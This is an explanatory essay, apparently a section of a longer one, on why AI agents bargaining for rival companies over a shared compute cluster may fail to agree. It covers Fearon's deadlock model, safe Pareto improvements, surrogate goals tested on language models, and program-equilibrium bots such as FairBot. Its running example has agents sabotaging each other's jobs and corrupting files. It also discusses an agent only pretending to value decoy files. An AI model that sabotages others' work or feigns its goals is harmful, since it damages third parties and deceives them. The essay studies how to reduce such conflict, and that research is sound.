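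A stubborn partner can exploit a flexible agent, because an agent that accepts either norm follows the other side's norm whenever the other side accepts only one. The next table applies this to the cluster, assuming that two flexible agents settle on each rule equally often. The first company's payoff is listed first.

| | Second agent is flexible | Second agent insists on B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent is flexible** | 3 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
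| **First agent insists on A** | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Each company does best if its own agent insists and the other's gives way, but if both agents insist, neither company gets anything. Making the agents more flexible has shifted the dispute from schedules to whose agent should be flexible. Each company may then rush to commit its agent irreversibly to insisting before the other does, which is known as a commitment race.

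Stastny and colleagues also prove that if rules A and B are both equilibria, and one agent insists on A while the other insists on B, each company gets at most the lower of its own payoffs under the two rules. That is 2 for the first company and 1 for the second. If the first company could get more than 2 by insisting on A against an agent that insists on B, it would have a reason to depart from B, and B would not be an equilibrium. Any agent that does well against a wider range of partners than these agents do has to give up being in equilibrium, and somebody can exploit it.

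The agents in these simplified experiments knew each other's payoffs and chose from a short list of welfare functions that the researchers had written. Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents might instead discuss which principles to use, for example by comparing the properties of the bargaining formulas.

### Language models in the same position

Language models can hold such a discussion, and because they have learned from much of the same human writing, they should disagree about norms less often. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) offers some support. Its groups of AI agents repeated an experiment in which people had discussed principles of distributive justice and chosen one. The same principle won in 29 of 33 AI groups and 23 of 34 human groups, and the disagreement rate was 9.1% for AI groups and 20.6% for human groups. Spanish-language agents began with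 more varied preferences than English or Mandarin ones and kept more of that variety.

Two agents may agree less readily when their principals stand to gain or lose by the choice. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models bargained fairly because of their pretraining, the early stage in which they learn from large amounts of text. This fairness is not guaranteed to last. Prompts that tell a model to pursue its own reward aggressively, which an operator can write in one sentence, are associated with less fair behaviour. In an older study, fine-tuning on reward destroyed the balance between the two sides of a negotiation.

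In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of language models repeatedly played the "Battle of the Sexes", another name for Bach or Stravinsky. By the end, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well. Mistral Large did worse, and Llama 3.1 405B was still largely uncoordinated. These models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones, but it suggests that the ability to settle on a joint choice varied a lot among fairly capable models.

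*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) compared agents that could send each other messages with agents that couldn't. Messages consistently helped in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best joint outcome is obvious and the difficulty is trust. In the Battle of the Sexes, they tended to hurt. This nearly direct comparison of the two problems fits the idea that talk helps agents more with mutual restraint than with choosing terms. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers ran fewer trials of the second game to save computing costs and the results varied widely across languages and models.

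The usual version of the game is also too easy to test how models handle normative disagreement. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), the players get 10 and 7 from one joint choice and 7 and 10 from the other. Tossing a coin or taking turns is obviously fair, and every impartial welfare function supports it. A model could learn to take turns there and still have no way to settle the cluster dispute, where the formulas conflict.

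According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), extra information in the prompt can easily change how language models play these games. One method, SCoT, significantly improved coordination by having a model predict the other player's move before choosing its own. The survey also describes GPT-4 as unforgiving, because it defected permanently after a single bad experience, even if its partner later cooperated. An agent like that would be a poor partner for anyone with a different idea of fairness, since one misunderstanding would permanently end its cooperation.

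### Why capable agents may still fail to agree

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine the reasonable expectation that much more capable agents would simply work these problems out. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities or better. They call a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for every agent involved. Such conflicts raise what they call the inefficiency puzzle of war, the question of why intelligent, rational parties would ever do something that leaves them all worse off than they could have been.

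Two standard explanations for conflict are that the parties have private information and that they can't commit to a deal. Agents that can disclose facts credibly and bind themselves would avoid some conflicts of both kinds. But agents can still miscoordinate, as two stubborn cluster agents do, and some might want conflict for its own sake, for example out of spite. Clifton and colleagues also consider agents that lose nothing from conflict, even where people would.

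#### Private information

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information can prevent worthwhile deals even between perfectly rational parties. Their theorem covers one seller with one item and one buyer. Each party knows what the item is worth to itself but knows only the probabilities of the other's possible values, which are independent of its own. The range of possible values for the seller must overlap with the range for the buyer at more than a single point, and no stretch of either range may have zero probability. Under these conditions, no trading procedure can have all four of these properties:

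1. Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
2. No outsider has to contribute money.
3. Each party does best by reporting its true value, provided the other does so too.
4. The item changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, and only then.

The seller is tempted to overstate its value for the item, and the buyer to understate its own. A procedure can reward both for honesty, but the rewards cost more than the trade produces.

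Suppose the first company owns an hour on the cluster and the second wants to buy it, and that each company's value for the hour is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when the hour is worth at least $25 more to the buyer. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but those are the least valuable ones, so the companies still get about 84% of the possible gain.

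The theorem applies only when the parties are unsure whether a deal is worthwhile. If both companies know that both gain from ruling out sabotage, they can agree to rule it out, however much each gains. Private information is therefore a bigger obstacle to substantive terms than to a truce, unless one side suspects that it will lose a bargaining advantage by agreeing to the truce.

A procedure with all four properties can exist if each party starts out owning half of the item. Two companies that begin with equal shares in a cluster may therefore find it easier to reallocate time than if one of them owned the whole cluster. The waste also disappears as the number of buyers and sellers of a private good grows, but for a public good, which everybody shares, the waste gets worse as the group grows.

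AI agents might get around the theorem by proving what their values are, perhaps by letting the other side inspect a copy of themselves, though the inspecting agent would need some assurance that the copy was true. But an agent that reveals how badly it needs an hour invites a higher price, so it has reason to disclose only if the other agent commits not to exploit the information. Di Giovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, note that research on mutually transparent computer agents had focused on games without private information, and that greater transparency might help with private information too.

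*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that information failures are especially likely between humans and AI systems. People struggle to measure what the systems can do or interpret how they work, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently. Differences in analysis should be much smaller between two copies of one model, though each copy may still keep secrets for its principal.

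#### Deals that a party can't commit to keep

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* also predicts commitment problems, including when one side is gaining power. The threats in the cluster example show how such a shift in power can lead to conflict. Suppose that if talks failed this month, the first company would get −5 and the second −1, so the companies adopt rule B under the Nash formula. Next month the first company will upgrade its agent. If talks failed then, it would get −1 and the second company −5, and the same formula would give rule A.

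The first company can promise to keep rule B after the upgrade, but it will then be strong enough to reopen the deal. The second company therefore expects 2 this month and 1 in every later month. If it could prevent the upgrade by attacking now, it would get −1 this month and 2 in every later month. It would lose 3 points this month and gain 1 in each later month, so it would come out ahead after more than three later months. Here, caring more about the future makes an attack more tempting. If both companies could commit to rule B, neither would need to fight.

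### Why a long future can delay a deal

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that a long future can make agreement harder to reach. Political scientists had mostly thought a long future helped cooperation, because it gives each party more to lose by cheating. Stein had treated cheating and the choice among outcomes as problems that arise in different kinds of situation. Fearon replied that almost every attempt at cooperation involves both, since states first bargain over which of several possible treaties to adopt and then have to enforce the one they chose.

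#### Enforcement

In the enforcement phase of his model, each state can gain by cheating until the other notices. If one is caught, both stop cooperating for good. Whether cooperation lasts depends on how long cheating goes unnoticed and on the states' discount rate, which measures how quickly later gains lose value for them.

If the payoffs in the data raids (3 for mutual restraint, 5 for a lone raid and 1 for mutual raiding) are monthly and the discount rate is 10% a month, restraint is the better choice as long as each firm would discover a raid within about 6.9 months. At a discount rate of 5%, the limit would double, so restraint is easier to sustain when firms care more about the future.

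Uneven terms make enforcement harder. If one firm got only 2 a month from the agreement, the other would have to discover its raids within about 2.9 months. Fearon draws the same conclusion for states of equal power, because the state that gets less from a lopsided deal is more tempted to cheat.

#### Bargaining

In the bargaining phase, each state holds out for its favourite of two treaties until one gives in. Fearon assumes that a deal z is worth z a year to state 1 and 1 − z to state 2. The two available deals are x, which state 1 prefers, and y, which state 2 prefers. Having no deal costs the states c₁ and c₂ a year, and r is the discount rate. If the states don't settle at once, the average time to agreement is:

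expected delay = (x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

As r approaches zero, the expected delay grows without limit. A patient state gains more from winning the better deal, because it will enjoy that deal for longer, and loses less by waiting.

The same reasoning applies to the cluster. While both agents hold out, the cluster is idle and each company gets nothing. In equilibrium, each agent concedes at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. The deadlock then lasts 1/(2r) months on average, where r is the monthly discount rate. That is five months at a rate of 10% and more than four years at 1%.

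A truce lengthens the deadlock. If the agents sabotaged each other while holding out, each company would lose 3 a month instead of getting 0, and at 10% a month the average deadlock would last only about a month and a half. In this equilibrium, the truce saves the companies nothing on average, because they hold out longer when they lose less by waiting. With or without it, each expects only what it would get by conceding at once. The truce would still benefit anyone else the sabotage would have hurt.

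Fearon doesn't predict a long deadlock in every case. Some equilibria are better, and in these one side may concede immediately. In one of his examples, where the discount rate is 10% a year and the states lose a lot by going without a deal, they agree within a year about 63% of the time even in the least efficient equilibrium.

His historical evidence is suggestive. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967 only when the American negotiators' authority was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued against giving up the arms race for little in return, on the grounds that the Soviet economy couldn't sustain it indefinitely. He knew the race was costly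 but thought his side could hold out longer.

Fearon warns against concluding from such cases that bargaining is generally a bigger obstacle than enforcement. States don't negotiate seriously if they expect cheating to ruin any deal, so the negotiations historians can study are mostly ones in which enforcement looked feasible.

#### How far the argument applies to AI agents

AI agents should find it easier than states to offer compromises, because they can draft proposals in seconds. Fearon's model allows only two deals, and he suggests that real states make few intermediate offers partly because each new one needs support from ministries and interest groups at home. When parties can propose any division and know each other's payoffs, bargaining theory typically predicts that they will agree immediately, however patient they are.

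But the deadlock can return when the parties have private information. Fearon cites a result by the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul about parties that are unsure of each other's bargaining strategies, as when each suspects the other might be stubborn. As the time between offers shrinks, almost any bargaining procedure becomes a contest over who can hold out longer. Agents that exchange offers very quickly are close to this case, so their speed may do little to shorten a deadlock, which has to last long enough for waiting to hurt the parties.

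An agent's patience in bargaining depends on whether its own future or its operator's is at stake. An agent that will soon be replaced has little reason to hold out for better terms. If the operator answers for its agents' promises and expects to use the cluster for years, the promises are easier to enforce, but there is also more reason to hold out. An operator could limit the deadlock by agreeing to short contracts. Fearon's model predicts faster agreement when the gains from cooperation will be short-lived, though a short contract won't help much if both sides expect its terms to set the pattern for the next one.

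Similarly, better monitoring that let agents check each other's conduct within minutes would make many more agreements enforceable, including quite lopsided ones, but it would also give the parties more possible terms to disagree about.

Experiments could test whether language-model agents behave this way. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* already compares single games with repeated ones, and games with a known number of rounds with games where the number is unknown. A closer test would use the cluster's uneven payoffs, vary how long the agents expect to deal with each other, and count the rounds before they first agree. If Fearon is right, agents that expect a longer relationship should sometimes take longer to reach a deal and then cheat on it less.

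## Making conflict less costly without settling the terms

Agents that can't agree on a schedule may still be able to reduce the harm from failing to agree. Suppose the cluster companies expect their agents to adopt rule A (long jobs first), worth 4 to the first company and 1 to the second, 80% of the time, and to end up in open conflict, worth −3 to each, the other 20%. The first company then expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.6, and the second expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. If conflict were worth −1 to each instead of −3 and nothing else changed, they would expect 3.0 and 0.6. Both companies would gain without having to decide whether rule A is fair.

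The condition that nothing else changes is hard to meet, because a milder conflict can also shift the terms of a deal. The next table assumes that talks still fail 20% of the time and that the agents otherwise follow the Nash formula.

| If talks fail, each company gets | When talks succeed | First company expects | Second company expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | A always | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| −1 | A 75% of the time | 2.6 | 0.8 |
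| 0 (idle cluster) | A half of the time | 2.4 | 1.2 |

When conflict causes a loss of 1, the whole benefit goes to the second company. A full truce leaves the first company worse off than before, so it has a reason to refuse. Conflict could also become more frequent. Even if the agents kept to rule A, the first company would lose from the milder conflict if it happened more than 28% of the time, and the second would lose if it happened more than 40% of the time.

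### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is meant to satisfy the condition. The principals arrange for conflict to do less damage, but have their agents bargain as if it would do as much damage as before.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or leave it to the other. An armed country can overrun an unarmed one, so by default both commissions raise armies. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war. The countries can instead jointly instruct their commissions to raise no army and, if both demand the desert, to treat the unarmed clash as if it were a war.

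| What the commissions do | Countries get by default | Commissions count it, under the new instruction, as | Countries actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each | −3 each | 1 each |
| Only one demands it | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Neither demands it | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The commissions face the same choice as before under new labels, so they should make the same decisions. A country that would have got the desert still gets it, and the only difference is that there is no war.

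For the formal definition, call the original game Γ and the game under the new instructions Γˢ. Π(Γ) is the outcome that the agents reach when they play Γ, which the principals may be unable to predict, and u gives the principals' real payoffs. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, for every principal,

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

It is a strict one if some principal also has a chance of doing better.

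"With certainty" means that the principals don't need to estimate how the original game would have gone, which is useful because they may disagree about it. If each cluster company is nearly sure that its own agent will win, the first expects close to 4 and the second close to 2, and no schedule gives them both that much. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that the parties may not state their expectations honestly, since a party that claims to expect victory is telling the other to give way.

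Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions about the agents:

1. Agents never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the other side does. Removing such actions doesn't change how they play.
2. Once no dominated actions are left, agents play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the labels of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

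The first assumption can fail if the agents can make further commitments of their own or meet repeatedly. The second can fail if labels matter, as they do when people settle on whichever option stands out. That assumption is doubtful for language models, since small changes to a prompt can change how they play.

The instructions must also be binding, visible to the other side, and conditional on the other side giving matching instructions. Otherwise Bobbesia could send an army against an unarmed Aliceland. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that with such instructions every safe Pareto improvement can be an equilibrium between the principals, provided that default play gives each at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it.

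Rules A and B are both Pareto-optimal, so without side payments, a safe Pareto improvement must leave the companies' payoffs unchanged whenever their agents would have adopted either rule. It can only change what happens when the agents would have failed to agree. This makes it the purest formal case of a compact that limits harm without settling each company's share.

It also preserves any advantage that one side gets from its threats. Suppose failed talks left the cluster idle, but the agents still bargained as if failure would lead to sabotage. The companies would expect 3.2 and 0.8, whereas the ordinary truce in the table above gives them 2.4 and 1.2. Both arrangements prevent the same damage, but the second company would prefer the truce.

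### Surrogate goals

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to do this with a single agent in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in a blog post the next year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. (The center is a research organisation.) Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain it with a business owner, Bob, whose AI agent faces threats from a rival, Alice:

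1. Alice wants Bob out of the local market. She could threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business.
2. Bob picks a substitute act that costs Alice the same but does him no harm, such as burning $100 of her own money.
3. He makes his agent care as much about preventing the substitute as about preventing the advertisements, and lets Alice see that it does.
4. Alice can now threaten to burn the money. The agent is as likely to give in as before, so she loses nothing by switching.
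5. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she is $100 poorer and Bob is unharmed.

Alice has no positive reason to switch to the substitute threat, because both threats work equally well. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertisements. But if Alice ignores the substitute anyway, perhaps through incompetence, the agent will respond to her differently from how Bob would have wanted.

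Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in, but this would hurt Alice, so she might resist it. He could also pay her to leave him alone, but he would have to work out how much her threats were worth. A surrogate goal avoids both problems.

On the cluster, each company could set up a folder of worthless decoy files and make its agent care about them as much as about the real ones. In a conflict, the agents would still kill each other's jobs but would corrupt only decoys. The companies might then lose 1 each, while their agents still bargained as if they would lose 3.

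A surrogate goal requires only one side to change its agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer give another example of a one-sided improvement. Two robots share a resource, and the second guards it closely because the first would otherwise steal from it. The guarding slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal but have it choose between projects as if it were still stealing under guard. The second robot can then guard less closely, and both owners do better whichever projects the robots choose.

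### A test with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing the burning of money. They built 101 scenarios, each with three versions of a threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The third version contains a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

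The researchers sampled each model 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They tested four methods:

- **Simple prompt.** The prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it answers ordinary ones.
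- **Three steps.** The model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the matching ordinary threat, and responds to the translation. Each step is a separate conversation.
- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned for the translation.

The separate conversations matter because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less likely to give in. In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision sees only the ordinary threat.

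Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt much worse. The researchers also looked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat. An agent with a badly implemented surrogate goal might, for example, campaign against an artist who burns banknotes. The three-step method changed the models' choices in these scenarios by about 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it didn't. It also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard benchmarks, mostly because the model refused more questions, but it didn't have this effect on GPT-4.

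Oesterheld and colleagues therefore favour the three-step method. It isn't fully reliable, since GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. These models are several generations old, and the detection and translation steps should be easier for newer ones.

The experiment also left out much of what makes threats difficult. Some models at first never gave in, while others gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, so the researchers wrote prompts to make the default behaviour more varied and sensible. The models could only give in or refuse, and no threatening agent had to choose a threat or decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. Developers can therefore build the behaviour, but whether it would deflect a real threat is still untested. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from an agent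 with and without a surrogate goal. It would also help to know whether models already reason in ways that rule out safe Pareto improvements, and DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, plans tests for this.

### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that principals can't or won't assign probabilities to how their agents will play. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether principals who do assign these probabilities, and who want the highest expected payoff, would also choose a safe Pareto improvement. In their model, each principal submits a program that can read the other's program before acting.

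In their example, two assistants have to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal may think the other's program will probably yield to a firm demand, and so submit a program that always insists on that principal's favourite slot. Both choices are reasonable given those beliefs, but the meeting doesn't happen.

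A renegotiation program has a default, such as insisting on slot 1, and a procedure for when the defaults clash:

1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate too.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, such as slot 3 in place of no meeting, it plays its part in the improvement.
4. Otherwise it plays its default.

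A principal might worry that willingness to renegotiate would weaken its position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that it won't if the principal is certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. Punishment is absent if any program that doesn't end up renegotiating with the principal's program treats it just as it would have treated the principal's default program. Under that condition, renegotiation makes no difference when the programs propose different improvements, and it can only help when they propose the same one.

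The proof depends on that certainty. Someone could write a program that demands more from anyone who shows willingness to compromise. DiGiovanni and colleagues find this implausible, because the willingness has done the other side no harm. But people sometimes read flexibility as weakness, and a language model trained on their writing might too. The formal model also assumes that the principals know each other's payoffs and choose their programs simultaneously. If one chose first, its decision to renegotiate might reveal something about how badly it needed a deal.

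### Whether the other side believes the substitution

A company would do best if its agent only pretended to care about the decoy files, because the other agent would then threaten those files and the company could ignore the threats. The other agent can see this incentive, so without good evidence that the concern is genuine, it may keep threatening the real files. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues accept that a surrogate goal works only if it is credible.

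Disbelief need not hurt the company much, though. If its agent responds to threats against the real files exactly as before, the company is no worse off than without the decoys. This is an advantage of making the agent care equally about the real files and the decoys. If the agent had instead become less willing to give in to real threats, an opponent that didn't believe in the decoys would carry out more of those threats.

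Another reply is to avoid relying on what an agent cares about. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses commitments that the parties can check afterwards. The parties commit to a real action for every combination of moves in a *token game*, where the moves are labels with no effect by themselves. They then play the game. Once the labels are known, each side can see whether the other does what it promised, without inspecting its goals.

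This approach is limited because the parties keep their real preferences, so the token game must reproduce the original game in real payoffs, up to a change of scale. On the cluster, it cannot do this and also make conflict less harmful without side payments. Both rules are Pareto-optimal, so the first company's payoffs under them must stay at 4 and 2, and any change of scale that preserves both numbers also keeps its payoff for conflict at −3.

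Payments help in some games. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe two drivers in a game of Chicken. If both dare, they crash and get −9 each. If one dares and the other swerves, they get 5 and 1, and if both swerve, they get 3 each. The second driver can also concede completely, which gives the pair 8 and 0. It would never choose this on its own, but 8 is the largest total available. If the drivers commit to using that option and sharing the proceeds, they can turn 5 and 1 into 5 and 3, and 3 each into 4 each. For the case where both dare, they commit to a lottery between crashing and both swerving instead of a sure crash, which raises the payoff to −2 each. Every outcome is now better for at least one driver and worse for neither, and the strategic choice is the same.

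This goes a little beyond limiting harm, because the driver who swerves gets a larger share of the total. In randomly generated games, payments produced larger safe Pareto improvements than earlier methods did, and produced them much more often. But on the cluster, payments could help only the first company. Rule A already has the highest total, so the second company's payoff of 1 under A can't change. Any rescaling of its payoffs around 1 that made conflict less bad for it would also make rule B worse for it.

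### Whether milder conflict invites more of it

Making conflict less harmful usually gives agents less reason to avoid it, which is why a truce lengthened the deadlock in Fearon's model. Safe Pareto improvements avoid this problem by leaving the agents' incentives unchanged. If the cluster agents counted each idle month as a loss of 3, they would settle without sabotage as quickly as they would if they were sabotaging each other.

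This reply applies better to the agents than to the people who direct them. A manager who knows that conflict now destroys only decoys may choose a more aggressive agent or tell the current one to hold out for longer. Retraining could have the same effect. If a company trains its agent on the business's actual losses from conflict, the agent will learn that those losses are small and will gradually lose the surrogate goal. The companies would therefore have to commit to how they train and instruct their agents as well as to the milder form of conflict.

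Attacking the substitute must also take as much effort as attacking the original. If corrupting decoys is easier than corrupting protected files, the attacker can make more threats for the same effort, and the agent that cares about the decoys will give in more often.

### Which improvement to adopt

There may be several safe Pareto improvements, and the parties may rank them differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine another version of the desert dispute in which Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert if the countries' unarmed demands conflict. Both countries prefer this to war, but Bobbesia prefers the version in which they get 1 each. The countries therefore still have a bargaining problem, now over how to avoid the damage.

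Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a party can accept whichever improvement the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. The accommodating party still benefits, because the best improvements in such disputes remove the conflict. If both sides are accommodating, they need a way to break the tie, but that should be easier than settling the original dispute. But an accommodating party gives up most of its say over how to divide the gains, so each side would still prefer the other to be the accommodating one.

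DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that requires less generosity. Each program announces a set of improvements it would accept, and if the sets overlap, a rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under assumptions like those in their first result, each principal is at least as well off accepting improvements up to the *Pareto meet minimum*, the point where each party gets its lowest payoff among all the Pareto-optimal outcomes.

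On the cluster, the Pareto meet minimum is 2 for the first company (its payoff under rule B) and 1 for the second (its payoff under rule A). The companies could reach it by using each rule a third of the time and leaving the cluster idle for the remaining third. The idle time is wasteful, but it keeps either company from gaining by holding out for the fallback. The second company gets 1 from either the fallback or rule A, so it has no reason to refuse A in the hope of getting the fallback. The same holds for the first company and rule B.

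If this fallback replaced open conflict in the 20% of cases where talks fail, and nothing else changed, the companies would expect 3.6 and 1.0 instead of 2.6 and 0.2. Compacts of this kind could therefore recover most of what conflict destroys without a shared idea of fairness. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guarantee can't be raised in general. Above the Pareto meet minimum, a principal may reasonably refuse a further improvement because it hopes for a better one, so the choice between rule A and rule B remains open.

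## Commitment by reading one another's programs

Safe Pareto improvements only work if principals can bind their agents to instructions that the other side can see. Software offers an unusual way to do this because a program can be read as well as run. Two agents that show each other their code can each promise to hold back if the other does, and each can check the other's promise before acting.

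### Program equilibrium

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studies the kind of game that DiGiovanni and colleagues later used, in which players submit programs that can read one another. For the prisoner's dilemma, he proposes a program that works like this:

1. Compare the other player's program with this one, character by character.
2. If the two texts are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

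In the data raids, each firm gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both raid, while a lone raider gets 5 and its victim 0. If both firms submit this program, the texts match and each firm gets 3. If the second firm submits anything else, the texts differ and the first firm's program raids, so the second firm gets at most 1. Neither firm can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*. It holds even if the firms meet only once and have no court to enforce their promises.

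Some businesses already use a cruder version of this commitment by promising to match their competitors' prices. When every shop makes this promise, a shop that cuts its price knows that the others will follow, so it gains little from the cut. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that such promises can keep prices at the level a monopolist would charge.

The exact-copy program is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that a tiny irrelevant change, such as an added comment, makes it defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but it would cover only those the programmer had thought of.

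### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues instead have each program check how the other will behave. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a formal system of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

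Two FairBots also cooperate when they meet, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. This is less obvious, since each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it does so itself, and both might seem likely to fail to find one and defect. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then it is true. The theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself.

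For two FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If this statement had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates. Each would then cooperate, so the statement would be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the FairBots' code, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate.
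5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can use somewhat different formal systems. They also don't need unlimited time. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that looks only for proofs up to a fixed length, and two copies of it cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have checked results of this kind with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs.

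FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, although it could exploit them without being punished. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but exploits unconditional cooperators, so a peace among PrudentBots protects only programs that would retaliate.

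### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also predict another's behaviour by running it. But if each program starts by running the other, neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it.

Suppose each program has a 5% chance of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise, the first firm's program simulates the second's, which may simulate the first's, and so on. The chain ends after 20 runs on average, when a program cooperates without simulating the other. Every earlier program then copies that cooperation, and both firms hold back. A program that always raids gets 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, which is much less than it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, which starts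 by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move.

Reducing the probability to 1% would lower the raider's average to 1.04 but lengthen the chain to about 100 runs. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times among this approach's problems, and they would matter a lot if each run used a large AI model.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that with three or more parties, the number of simulations can grow without end if each program simulates two others. Simulating one randomly chosen party avoids this, but then it may be unclear whom to punish, because a second party that defects may have been punishing the third for an earlier defection.

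Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many rounds to simulate. The programs can then reconstruct the same history and identify who defected first. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain every outcome that exact-copy programs can.

### Many enforceable outcomes

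Tennenholtz also proves a general result about which outcomes program equilibria can sustain. It uses each player's *security level*, the most that the player can be sure of getting when all the others try to keep its payoff low:

security level = minimum over the others' strategies of (maximum over the player's own strategies of its payoff)

The *folk theorem for program games* states that a program equilibrium can produce a set of payoffs if and only if

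- the players can achieve those payoffs by some combination of strategies, each choosing independently, and
- every player gets at least its security level.

To prove that all such payoffs are possible, Tennenholtz writes a program that contains each player's part in the chosen outcome and a punishment for each player. If all players submit this program, each plays its part. If one submits a different program, the others hold that player to its security level, so it can't gain by switching.

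In the data raids, each firm's security level is 1, which it can guarantee by raiding. The firms can therefore sustain mutual restraint, worth 3 to each. But they can also sustain an arrangement in which the second firm never raids and the first raids 60% of the time, which gives the first an average of 4.2 and the second 1.2. The second firm still has no reason to change its program, because the first would then raid every time and leave it with at most 1. Constant mutual raiding also remains an equilibrium, as Duclaux and colleagues note, since neither firm gains by switching away from a program that always raids if the other uses one too.

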